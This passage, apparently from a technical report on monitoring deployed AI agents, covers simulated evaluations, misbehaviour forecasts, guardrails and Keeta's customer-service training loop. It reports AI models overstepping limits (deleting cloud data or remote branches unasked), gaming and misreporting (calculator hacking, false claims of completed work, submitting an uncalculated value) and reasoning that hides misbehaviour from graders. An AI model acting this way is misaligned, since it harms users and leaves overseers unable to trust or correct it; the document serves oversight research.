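- A copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run commands on this copy if they don't need a network or other outside data.
- A database of past tool calls and responses, which shows what real responses look like.
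- Read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the evaluation gave a judge model the real and simulated endings of the same task and had it pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the endings apart. Each kind of help raised this rate on its own, and the gains added up when the kinds were combined.

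A score near 50% shows only that this judge could not reliably tell simulated runs from real ones. Developers want to forecast rates of misbehaviour, so it is more reassuring that GPT-5.4's rates were close to those in the real runs when it redid its own tasks with simulated tools.

For the next two models, the judge picked the simulated ending less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The judge had also changed, to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the drop may not mean the simulation got worse. But the record of the original run is less useful when a new model takes a very different route, so the simulator has to invent more of what the agent sees.

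### Forecasts without private conversations

Outside researchers usually can't get a company's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the transcripts.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The fault rates estimated from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used the estimates to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault in live use, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance, but a weak basis for choosing between two models.

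*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat's recorded conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the live rate, although they predate the model by more than a year. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, which is accurate enough to separate common faults from very rare ones but not to show whether a fault's rate will double.

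Predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. A public collection of short chats is therefore a poor basis for assessing an agent.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A grader that can't see a model's doubts has little chance of noticing that the model hid them.

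Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mainly measure ordinary faults, such as false statements or poorly judged refusals, rather than dangerous behaviour. The judge may also be biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with a second OpenAI model barely changed the order, but both judges could have the same bias.

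### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI has published forecasts from the method in several system cards, the documents in which it reports a model's safety tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) stated that nobody could fairly check those forecasts because the simulation had since changed too much. In April, OpenAI forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.5. In June, it forecast 8.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment. Developers can check a forecast only if they keep the old procedure or rerun the forecast with the new one before looking at the live results.

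Instead of that check, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo its own live conversations and compared the rates of unwanted behavior in the original and redone versions. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. Chance could explain most of the gaps for forbidden content, but not several of the gaps for the other faults.

The June forecasts also compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulated environment halves both models' fault rates, the ratio between them is still correct, but the comparison does not remove an error that affects only the new model. From this comparison, OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, to about 70 per 100,000 replies, and false claims of completed work to fall by about 30%. It used a loose significance threshold, at which up to one comparison in ten will look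 significant when nothing has changed, and did not correct for testing many faults at once. The simulation produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version underestimated that fault 21-fold.

One June forecast can be roughly checked against real use. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. The check is not fully independent, because some of the recorded tasks came from employees using an early version of the model.

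OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for ChatGPT, returned to difficult prompts for forbidden content and gave no forecast of live rates. It also included tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. In those tests, the share of safe replies about self-harm fell to 90.1%, from 96.7% for the previous model, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in live experiments. Such tests are meant to be harder than real use, so both results can be right, even though they would lead to different forecasts.

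In the safety and alignment sections of its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI forecast behaviour only for its employees' coding work, not for ChatGPT, and did not compare the June forecasts with the rates later seen in live use. On 54,218 recorded tasks, graders flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for seriously objectionable actions, a fall of 53%. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

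Astra's greater awareness of being tested might explain some of the fall, but the gap was slightly larger, at 57%, among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness. A harder problem is that the graders judge misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall may therefore be misbehaviour that the graders failed to recognise.

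## How do live findings change guardrails?

Simulation and forecasts will miss some failures. Developers can often change a guardrail sooner than they can retrain a model to remove a failure. But a poor guardrail causes its own failures, such as refusing customers with valid claims, so developers need to test and observe it as carefully as they do the agent.

### Which guardrail suits which failure

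| Guardrail | Example at the shop | Live finding that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The payment service rejects any refund larger than the order | Software can recognise the failure from exact facts, such as an amount |
| Permission limit | The agent can read a customer's address but can't change it | The agent used access that its job doesn't require |
| Classifier | A model screens messages for threats or requests for other customers' data | The harm depends on meaning, which a fixed rule can't capture |
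| Check on a proposed action | A second model compares each refund with what the customer asked for | The agent used a permitted tool in the wrong situation |
| Human approval | An employee approves refunds above 100 dollars | Mistakes are rare but expensive or hard to reverse |
| Operating limit | The agent passes all orders from abroad to an employee | Failures cluster in one kind of situation, and nobody has fixed the cause |

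Waymo imposed an operating limit in November 2026 when it paused driverless rides on freeways. Huo and colleagues advise teams to decide in advance which actions need human review before they happen, which need it afterwards, and which don't need it.

Fixed rules are the most predictable guardrails, but they can't express every policy. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared developers' security instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its built-in permission controls. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, and human labels supported far fewer matches. For example, enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires checking what a file contains, which permission rules don't do.

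Developers combine several kinds of guardrails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which tools that only read files run freely, as do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits later. A classifier judges riskier actions before they happen. Anthropic tuned it to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions because internal testing had produced examples of both. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

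### Retraining or a refund rule?

Suppose traces show that the agent sometimes refunds the same order twice. The shop can retrain the agent on corrected examples, or it can limit the payment service to one refund per order. Retraining makes the mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it may change other behaviour.

However, the rule also blocks valid refunds. Suppose 30 of the month's 20,000 refunds are duplicates, and another 400 are valid second refunds to customers who returned a kettle one week and a toaster the next. The rule would stop all 30 duplicates, but it would block the 400 as well. Capping total refunds at the price of the order would let the 400 through but would also allow two refunds for a 40-dollar kettle in a 100-dollar order. Allowing one refund per returned item is a better rule, provided the shop's records identify each item.

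The shop should add the item rule first and then retrain the agent. Even with the rule in place, an agent that keeps proposing duplicates will waste customers' time and may tell them that a second payment is coming.

When the harm depends on meaning, developers can retrain the guardrail instead of the agent. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor does this with a small classifier. Once employees confirm a new kind of harm that the classifier missed in live use, other models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system trains a new version. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and passed the other to employees after two failed attempts.

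The old classifier made different mistakes on two new threats. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless ones. On the other threat, it caught 97% of harmful requests but blocked 67% of harmless ones, a problem that its detection rate alone would have hidden. Ming and colleagues keep every training example that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, then add easier ones, mostly of the type it already handles well. After retraining, detection was about 98% or higher for both threats, with false alarms below 2%.

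### When the written policy is wrong

A guardrail can correctly enforce a policy that is written wrongly. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline policy that offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. The airline meant to compensate delayed customers whether or not they wanted to change anything, so a guardrail that follows the written policy will block valid payments.

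PolicyBank turns a written policy into a set of conditions for using each tool. After each test conversation, a separate model reads the trace and a developer's feedback, then adds a condition, revises one or leaves the set unchanged. In later conversations, the agent looks up the relevant conditions. This changes how the agent interprets the policy, but developers still need a separate guardrail to enforce that interpretation.

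Choi and colleagues tested PolicyBank on new variants of tau-bench tasks where the written policy conflicted with the benchmark's expected answer. With Gemini 3 Pro, PolicyBank raised the agent's success rate on the airline variants from 1% to 74%. The rate reached 90% when a person wrote the clarification, so PolicyBank closed 82% of the gap (73 of 89 percentage points). When developers reported only whether each test had passed, without explaining what should have happened, the success rate was 31%.

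PolicyBank was less consistent than the human clarification, with a 48% chance of succeeding in all four attempts compared with 87%. The test also favoured the method, because each set of variants came straight after the task that exposed the problem, and the feedback came from a trusted source, which would be more reliable than complaints from live customers.

One revision was too broad. After learning that travel insurance covered more than illness and bad weather, the agent allowed a customer to cancel for a reason the insurance didn't cover. A later test exposed the mistake, and PolicyBank narrowed the condition.

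### Updating a guardrail safely

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes how Uber updates a model that screens messages to and from its customer-facing agents. The shop could adapt the procedure as follows.

1. Collect missed harms and wrongly blocked actions. At Uber, a stronger model judges unlabelled conversations without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Reviewers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements. The block rate alone can't show how many mistakes the guardrail makes, because it also rises when harmful requests become more common.
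2. Divide the examples into one set for designing the change and another for testing it. Near-identical examples and related conversations must stay in the same set, or the test will be too easy.
3. Propose a change. Uber uses software to group the errors and draft new wording, but that software can't alter labels, approve its own draft or change the live guardrail.
4. Test the change on simulated harms and replayed ordinary traffic. Uber sets minimum standards for clear-cut cases, difficult or hostile cases, and a sample of live traffic, and a new version must meet all of them.
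5. Run the new version in shadow mode. It judges live traffic while the old version still makes the decisions, and reviewers examine the cases where the two disagree.
6. Release it gradually after a person approves it, and keep the old version ready to restore.
7. Watch how users and agents respond to the new version.

Developers can use log replay for part of the fourth step, checking whether the new guardrail would have blocked each recorded refund. They need closed-loop simulation to find out what the agent does after a block.

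The first step should include false alarms because they often share a cause. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false alarms from a model that checks agents' actions and found that 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. At the shop, a similar model might flag every refund because refunds move money.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research shows why the second step matters. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult,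 so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

Shadow mode can catch mistakes before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's output for plausible but invented content. Its first live run in shadow mode revealed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed. Before looking at the shadow results, Wu also set the conditions for switching the program on, which made it harder to relax the standard afterwards.

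The program then raised no alarms during 12 days of full operation, so Wu reported its live precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined rather than perfect. A guardrail may also raise no alarms because it isn't working. At one point during development, Wu's program was switched on but had no effect. Developers can check for this by planting a harmless test case that should trigger an alarm.

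### How agents and users respond to guardrails

*MENTOR* (2026) found that agents often repeated a blocked call, or tried other forbidden ones, until they ran out of attempts. Its guardrail suggests a specific permitted call, such as booking an economy seat when the rules forbid business class. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail gives the agent an explanation of what was wrong and a limited number of retries. If the agent still fails, the guardrail alerts a person and passes on the full history.

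Claude Code handles blocks in a similar way. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Without this process, even rare false alarms would be disruptive. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and the errors are independent, a session with 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

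People adapt to guardrails too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also created rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers to measure how carefully people check permission requests. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after at least 50 requests. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised detection by less than one percentage point.

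The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that an employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day is checking each one. It can occasionally add a fake bad refund to the queue to see whether the employee rejects it. It should also watch for customers who make several claims just below the 100-dollar approval limit.

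### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose the agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A check detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

- Harmful actions flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless actions flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flagged actions that are harmful: 90 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 1.8%

If the guardrail blocks everything it flags, it stops about 56 harmless actions for every harmful one.

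A second, more careful check can examine only the 5,090 flagged actions. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

- Harmful actions still flagged: 90 × 0.95 = 85.5
- Harmless actions still flagged: 5,000 × 0.02 = 100
- Share of flagged actions that are harmful: 85.5 ÷ 185.5 ≈ 46%

Overall detection falls from 90% to 85.5%, but false alarms fall by 98%. If an employee needs two minutes to review each flagged action, the second check cuts review time from about 170 hours to six.

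With the second check, the shop avoids about 4,900 false alarms but misses 4.5 more harmful actions on average. The check is worthwhile unless one missed harmful action is worse than about 1,100 false alarms. Refunding a kettle twice almost certainly isn't that bad, but deleting the customer database might be.

The second check can also cost much more per action than the first, since it runs on only about 0.5% of actions. If it costs 100 times as much per action, adding it raises the total cost by about half. Running it on every action in place of the first check would cost 100 times as much as running the first check alone.

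The 2% figure has to be measured on cases that the first check flagged. These cases are harder than ordinary traffic, on which the second check may have a much lower false-alarm rate. Two checks with the same weaknesses will also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Results from deployed classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its chat models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 live conversations and required 23.7% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses less computation and evaluates each reply together with the request that led to it.

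The table compares the successor with Claude Code's auto mode and Uber's guardrail. The systems address different harms, and their results use different measures, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

| System | Missed harms | Blocked or refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of live traffic, in shadow mode | 3.5% of the previous generation's extra computation |
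| Claude Code auto mode | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 0.4% of harmless actions, from 10,000 real tool calls | A small number of extra tokens per tool call |
| Persona Guardrail | Under 2% in live use | Under 1% of legitimate interactions in live use | Under 0.1 seconds for at least 90% of model calls in load tests |

In Constitutional Classifiers++, a small classifier reads the protected model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final decision combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors from these two types of classifier were more independent of each other than errors from two separate language models, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

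The 0.05% includes any harmful requests the system correctly flagged, so it wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic. But the fall from 0.38% probably overstates the improvement, because a previous-generation system in the same study refused only 0.073%. The large reduction in computation is clearer, although some of it came from newer models and more efficient software.

Auto mode shows the same trade-off as the arithmetic above. Its first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. The second stage cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

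A harder test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied the scope and risk of the task. Auto mode missed 81% of actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 20% of acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that did. The scenarios may be much harder than ordinary work, so these figures don't estimate the live miss rate either.

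Anthropic also compared live sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the tester study, but users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

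Uber's results show that developers can improve a guardrail by studying its mistakes. On a test set of customer requests and agent replies, a guardrail using a list of permitted activities wrongly approved 9.9% of the cases it should have blocked. Pal and colleagues reworded the list after reading the errors, which cut that share to 4.7% without increasing false alarms. Adding a list of forbidden activities cut it further, to 2.0%, but raised false alarms from 3.6% to 8.2%. Uber's guardrail doesn't inspect the agent's tool calls, so at the shop it could miss a duplicate refund if the agent's final message looked normal.

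### What would a blocked action have done?

When a guardrail blocks a refund, nobody sees what would have happened if it had gone through. The refund might have been a duplicate, or the customer might have had a valid claim. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are available only for allowed actions.

A successful guardrail can make a fault seem to have gone away. If the payment service blocks every duplicate refund, the shop will record none, even if the agent attempts them as often as before. Someone may then remove the rule because it seems unnecessary. The shop should log every blocked request, including the state of the order and the ledger, and track how often the agent makes such requests.

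The consequences of a blocked action have to be inferred, even when the action looks clearly dangerous. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors during model training. That is a reasonable conclusion from the commands, but nobody knows whether another safeguard would have prevented the shutdown.

Shadow mode provides some of the missing evidence because the old guardrail still makes the decisions, so the shop can see what happens to refunds that the new one would have blocked. After the new guardrail is released, the shop could let through a random 5% of the refunds under five dollars that it would block, and count each as 20 when estimating outcomes. The shop shouldn't do this with large payments or actions it can't reverse.

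The shop can use simulation to check blocked refunds. Developers restart each conversation from just before the block, with the guardrail off, and run it several times, since the agent might notice its mistake and correct it. If 90 of 200 blocked refunds usually end with the customer receiving too much, the guardrail was probably right to block those 90 and wrong to block many of the other 110.

When Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on recorded attacks, they similarly graded the model's complete reply, even if a classifier would have stopped it partway through. This let them separate attacks that would have produced harmful information from those that would have failed even without a classifier.

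The simulated ledger can show whether a customer would have received two payments, but not whether the kettle was cracked. An employee has to check that by examining a sample of the blocked claims and perhaps asking for a photograph.

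## How does a complete loop work in a customer-service agent?

Most of the studies so far cover only one or two steps of the learning loop. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) documents every step at Keeta, the overseas food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta's customer-service agent handles complaints about missing items, cold food, late couriers and refunds in Hong Kong, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and four other Gulf states.

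The agent originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with an in-house model that would cost less, reply faster and give the company more control over updates and data. The developers started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. During the study, the in-house model and GPT-5.4 each served some customers, so the developers could compare them over the same period.

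### Learning from the incumbent's conversations

The developers first trained the in-house model on about 15,000 of the incumbent's conversations, leaving out any that a grader faulted or lacked the evidence to judge. One type of request made up 37.8% of an early sample, so they balanced the training set as evenly as they could across regions and types of request.

This first version, V0, passed 93.0% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the model before training. But inspection confirmed faults in 6.42% of its simulated conversations, more than for the untrained model (5.59%) or GPT-5.4 (4.60%). Customers were also less satisfied with it than with GPT-5.4. The analysis by Ross and colleagues suggests that V0 had these problems because the incumbent's conversations contain few of the situations that V0's own mistakes create. V0 therefore had to serve real customers before developers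 could find out what to correct.

### Inspecting live conversations

Inspection runs around the clock. An outside model does the work, so the in-house model never judges its own conversations.

The system freezes each batch of conversations and hides some facts from the graders, including which model or version produced a conversation and any earlier quality scores. A grader that knew a conversation came from a weak version might judge the version instead of the behaviour.

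A screening model then gives each conversation a suspicion score and lists the evidence for it. Full analysis is expensive, so the system divides its capacity among three groups:

- **Suspicious:** conversations with the highest scores and clear evidence, which should yield the most faults.
- **Borderline:** conversations with scores near the threshold, which show where the screening model is unsure.
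- **Exploratory:** conversations with low scores or rare situations, which might reveal new kinds of fault.

If the system analysed only the suspicious group, it would keep finding the faults that the screening model already recognised.

For each selected conversation, an analyst model records what the customer wanted, which policy the agent followed, what the agent did or promised, and whether that broke a rule. The analyst must link every conclusion to evidence. A separate reviewer model challenges this analysis and decides whether the behaviour was faulty, correct or impossible to judge. A final check requires complete evidence and a single identifiable faulty turn. Clear verdicts also become new examples for the screening model.

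Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia on 1 August 2026 show why this takes several steps. In the first, an annoyed customer asked about the refund for a cancelled order. The agent never gave the refund's status and displayed an order from a different restaurant. This looked like a fault, but the software that identifies the customer's order hadn't found one. When that happens, the policy allows the agent only to ask the customer to choose an order. The reviewer rejected the first analysis and, after a correction, accepted that the agent had behaved correctly.

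In the second conversation, a customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed and told the agent which restaurant it was from. The agent looked up another restaurant's order, which had arrived three days earlier. When the customer objected, the agent acknowledged the mistake but displayed the same wrong order again. The customer confirmed it, and the agent transferred the conversation to an employee without checking the right order. The reviewer confirmed that this was a fault. The wrong restaurant appeared on screen in both conversations, so an alert for that mismatch could not have distinguished the two. The two inspections took 26 and 18.5 minutes.

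### When is the confirmed rate a lower bound?

The confirmed fault rate is the number of confirmed faults divided by all conversations in the batch, including those that nobody analysed. If inspection confirms 200 faults in 10,000 conversations, the rate is 2%. Jiang and colleagues call such a figure a lower bound, because any missed faults would make the true rate higher.

The confirmed rate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the confirmations are correct. Suppose 60 of the 200 conversations confirmed as faulty were actually acceptable, and inspection missed 30 real faults. The true number is then 170, or 1.7%, which is below the supposed lower bound. The confirmed rate is too high whenever wrong confirmations outnumber missed faults.

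Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well the confirmations agree with human judgments in the languages Keeta serves. Having people review random samples from each group, including conversations the system didn't select, would allow a weighted estimate like the one for the refund agent.

### Finding the cause before training

A confirmed fault doesn't always mean that the model should change. The outside model assigns each one to a cause, which determines the repair:

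| Cause | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model's decision | The error recurs with the same inputs and working tools | Write a correction and train on it |
| The written policy or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite the text |
| Tools or other surrounding software | A request has the wrong format or goes to the wrong place | Fix the software |
| The inspection | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Adjust the grader and discard the label |
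| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service, without judging the agent |

In the second Saudi conversation, the software that identifies orders repeatedly returned the wrong order, so the fault may lie partly or wholly in that software. Training the model on this conversation might teach it not to rely on a tool that developers should have repaired.

Where possible, the system replays a case with only the model, the policy or the tools changed. If it can't isolate the cause, it holds the case back from training. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the assigned causes are right, and wrong ones would put bad examples into the training set.

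### Correcting the first wrong decision

When the model is at fault, the system cuts the conversation just before the model's first wrong decision. It keeps the exact messages, policy and tool descriptions that the model had at that point. Later messages are unsuitable for training because the customer was responding to a mistake that a better version of the model wouldn't have made. If a tool failed first, the whole case goes to software repair, even if the model later made mistakes.

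Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then proposes the smallest change that would correct the decision. It has access to how the conversation ended, but the correction must rely only on information the agent had at the time. Suppose a tool reported that a courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction can remove that unsupported claim, but it can't add a status that arrived later. The correction must also follow the policy in force then, even if Keeta has since replaced it.

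A separate verifier checks each correction on seven points, including whether it fixes the observed fault and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. Passing these checks shows that the new decision is acceptable, but not that the conversation would have ended well.

Common faults could easily dominate the training set, so the developers typically keep at most two corrections for each recurring pattern of requests for a human and five for each pattern of formulaic sympathy. The last round used only 280 corrections, drawn from periods with different policies. Jiang and colleagues intended this mix to teach the model to follow whichever policy it receives, but they haven't tested whether it does.

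### Learning from the model's own replies

Keeta used on-policy self-distillation instead of the simplest approach, which is to train the model to copy each correction. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) developed the method for mathematics. One model acts as both student and teacher. In the paper's example, the student gets a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an answer. The teacher gets the same problem and the worked solution, which ends in 14. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is, without writing anything itself. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

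At Keeta, the student receives the conversation up to the wrong decision and writes a new reply. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the training round, and it also receives the diagnosis and the verified correction. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, the loss at each point is:

the sum of q(v) × ln(q(v) ÷ p(v)) over the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, or zero if that sum is negative

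Suppose a customer has just said that the agent is looking at the wrong order. The next token will begin either a request for the right order or another report on the old one. The student gives these options probabilities of 30% and 70%, while the better-informed teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The loss is:

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.79

Training raises the first probability and lowers the second, and the loss reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. For a token that the correction doesn't affect, such as one in a greeting, the student and teacher start with nearly the same probabilities, so the loss is close to zero. Jiang and colleagues believe this is why a few hundred corrections can change particular decisions without damaging the model's other behaviour.

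Like DAgger, this method trains the student model in situations that its own actions produced. But the student writes only one turn, and the software doesn't carry out any tool call in it, so the student gets no practice dealing with the consequences of its new decision.

In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation can teach an agent to act confidently without the information that justified the teacher's confidence. In one example, the teacher's instructions named the right data source. The trained student, which didn't have those instructions, queried the wrong source, declared the task complete and submitted a value it had never calculated. In the worst case, the agent performed worse after training than before. Keeta's rule that a correction must rely only on information the agent had should reduce this risk, but Jiang and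 colleagues didn't measure by how much.

Repeated rounds could cause further problems. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a close variant of the method made models forget more of their earlier abilities than an established form of reinforcement learning did, and sometimes made them collapse. The variant worked when the teacher's targets were stable and its guidance on each token was reliable. Keeta freezes the teacher within each round but uses the newly trained model as the teacher for the next, so errors can still carry over.

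*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) identifies collapse, in which the model gradually loses the ability to reason in different ways, as the method's main failure in mathematics. An average score can hide this loss. Keeta's model did not collapse in five rounds, but Keeta's tests didn't measure how varied the model's responses were.

### A simulated test with separate information

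Each new version of the agent is tested on the same fixed set of 559 simulated cases. Software generates these cases from Keeta's policy, focusing on points where a particular fact changes what the agent should do. The training corrections come from live conversations, so they have a separate source from the test cases.

In one kind of case, the records list an order as delivered but the customer says that nothing arrived. Each part of the simulation has different information:

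- The simulated customer knows that the food hasn't arrived. It can dispute the delivery only after the agent or a card on the screen reports one.
- The agent knows the policy, the customer's messages and the results of its own queries.
- The simulated business system holds the order record, but has no information about what the agent should do.
- The grader gets the pass conditions and uses them only after the run.

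If the simulated customer could read the order record, it might mention the delivery before the agent looked it up. The agent could then pass the test without checking the record.

The business records change only when someone carries out a valid action or a scheduled event comes due on a simulated clock. If the agent announces a refund without requesting one, no refund is made. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, avoid prohibited ones and leave the records in the right final state.

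This simulated business system also applies a change only once, even if the request is repeated. If the real payment service lacks that protection, the simulation could miss a double refund like the one for the kettle.

The pass conditions ignore tone and wording, so the inspection procedure then examines all 559 conversations for other faults. A combined score gives the two results equal weight:

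(simulated accuracy + 100 − confirmed fault rate) ÷ 2

A new version must score at least as high as the current one. Keeta then compares the two on live traffic, and a person decides whether to approve the new version.

### Results for six versions

The last column of the table shows the difference in live satisfaction between the in-house model and GPT-5.4 over the same dates. Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings that were four or five stars out of five.

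| Version | Live dates in 2026 | Simulated accuracy | Confirmed faults | Combined score | Live satisfaction gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 July–11 August | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 11–18 August | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 18–27 August | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 10–24 September | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
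| V5 | 5–15 October | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | All periods | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |

Confirmed faults fell by 69% overall, but nearly all the improvement came in the first and last updates. From V1 to V4, the rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.7%, a difference of about three cases in 559. Simulated accuracy peaked with V3 and ended about one point above where it began.

V5 passed six fewer cases than V4, but its confirmed faults fell from 23 to 11. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the fall in faults. This is only a rough guide, because the test treats the two sets of results as independent and both versions faced the same cases. A paired test would need both versions' results on each case.

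V5's score probably also overstates its performance a little. The developers trained four candidates with different settings, tested them all on the 559 cases and chose the best, so these cases were not a true held-out test. The bias in the fault rate may be small, because the four candidates had between 10 and 16 confirmed faults, all well below V4's 23. But two of them lost so much simulated accuracy that they would have failed the promotion rule. The fault counts also came from separate batches of reviews, some of which the reviewers had not finalised.

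### Did customers notice the improvement?

The first update improved both offline scores, but the live satisfaction gap widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points. Simulated accuracy rose by less than one case in 559, which is too little to matter. Confirmed faults fell by about a third, but the live ratings show no benefit from this.

Chance may explain why the gap widened. The p-value for V0's gap was 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If V1's gap was similarly uncertain, the change of 3.45 points is about 1.2 times its standard error. Readers can't check this because Jiang and colleagues don't publish the number of ratings or a p-value for V1.

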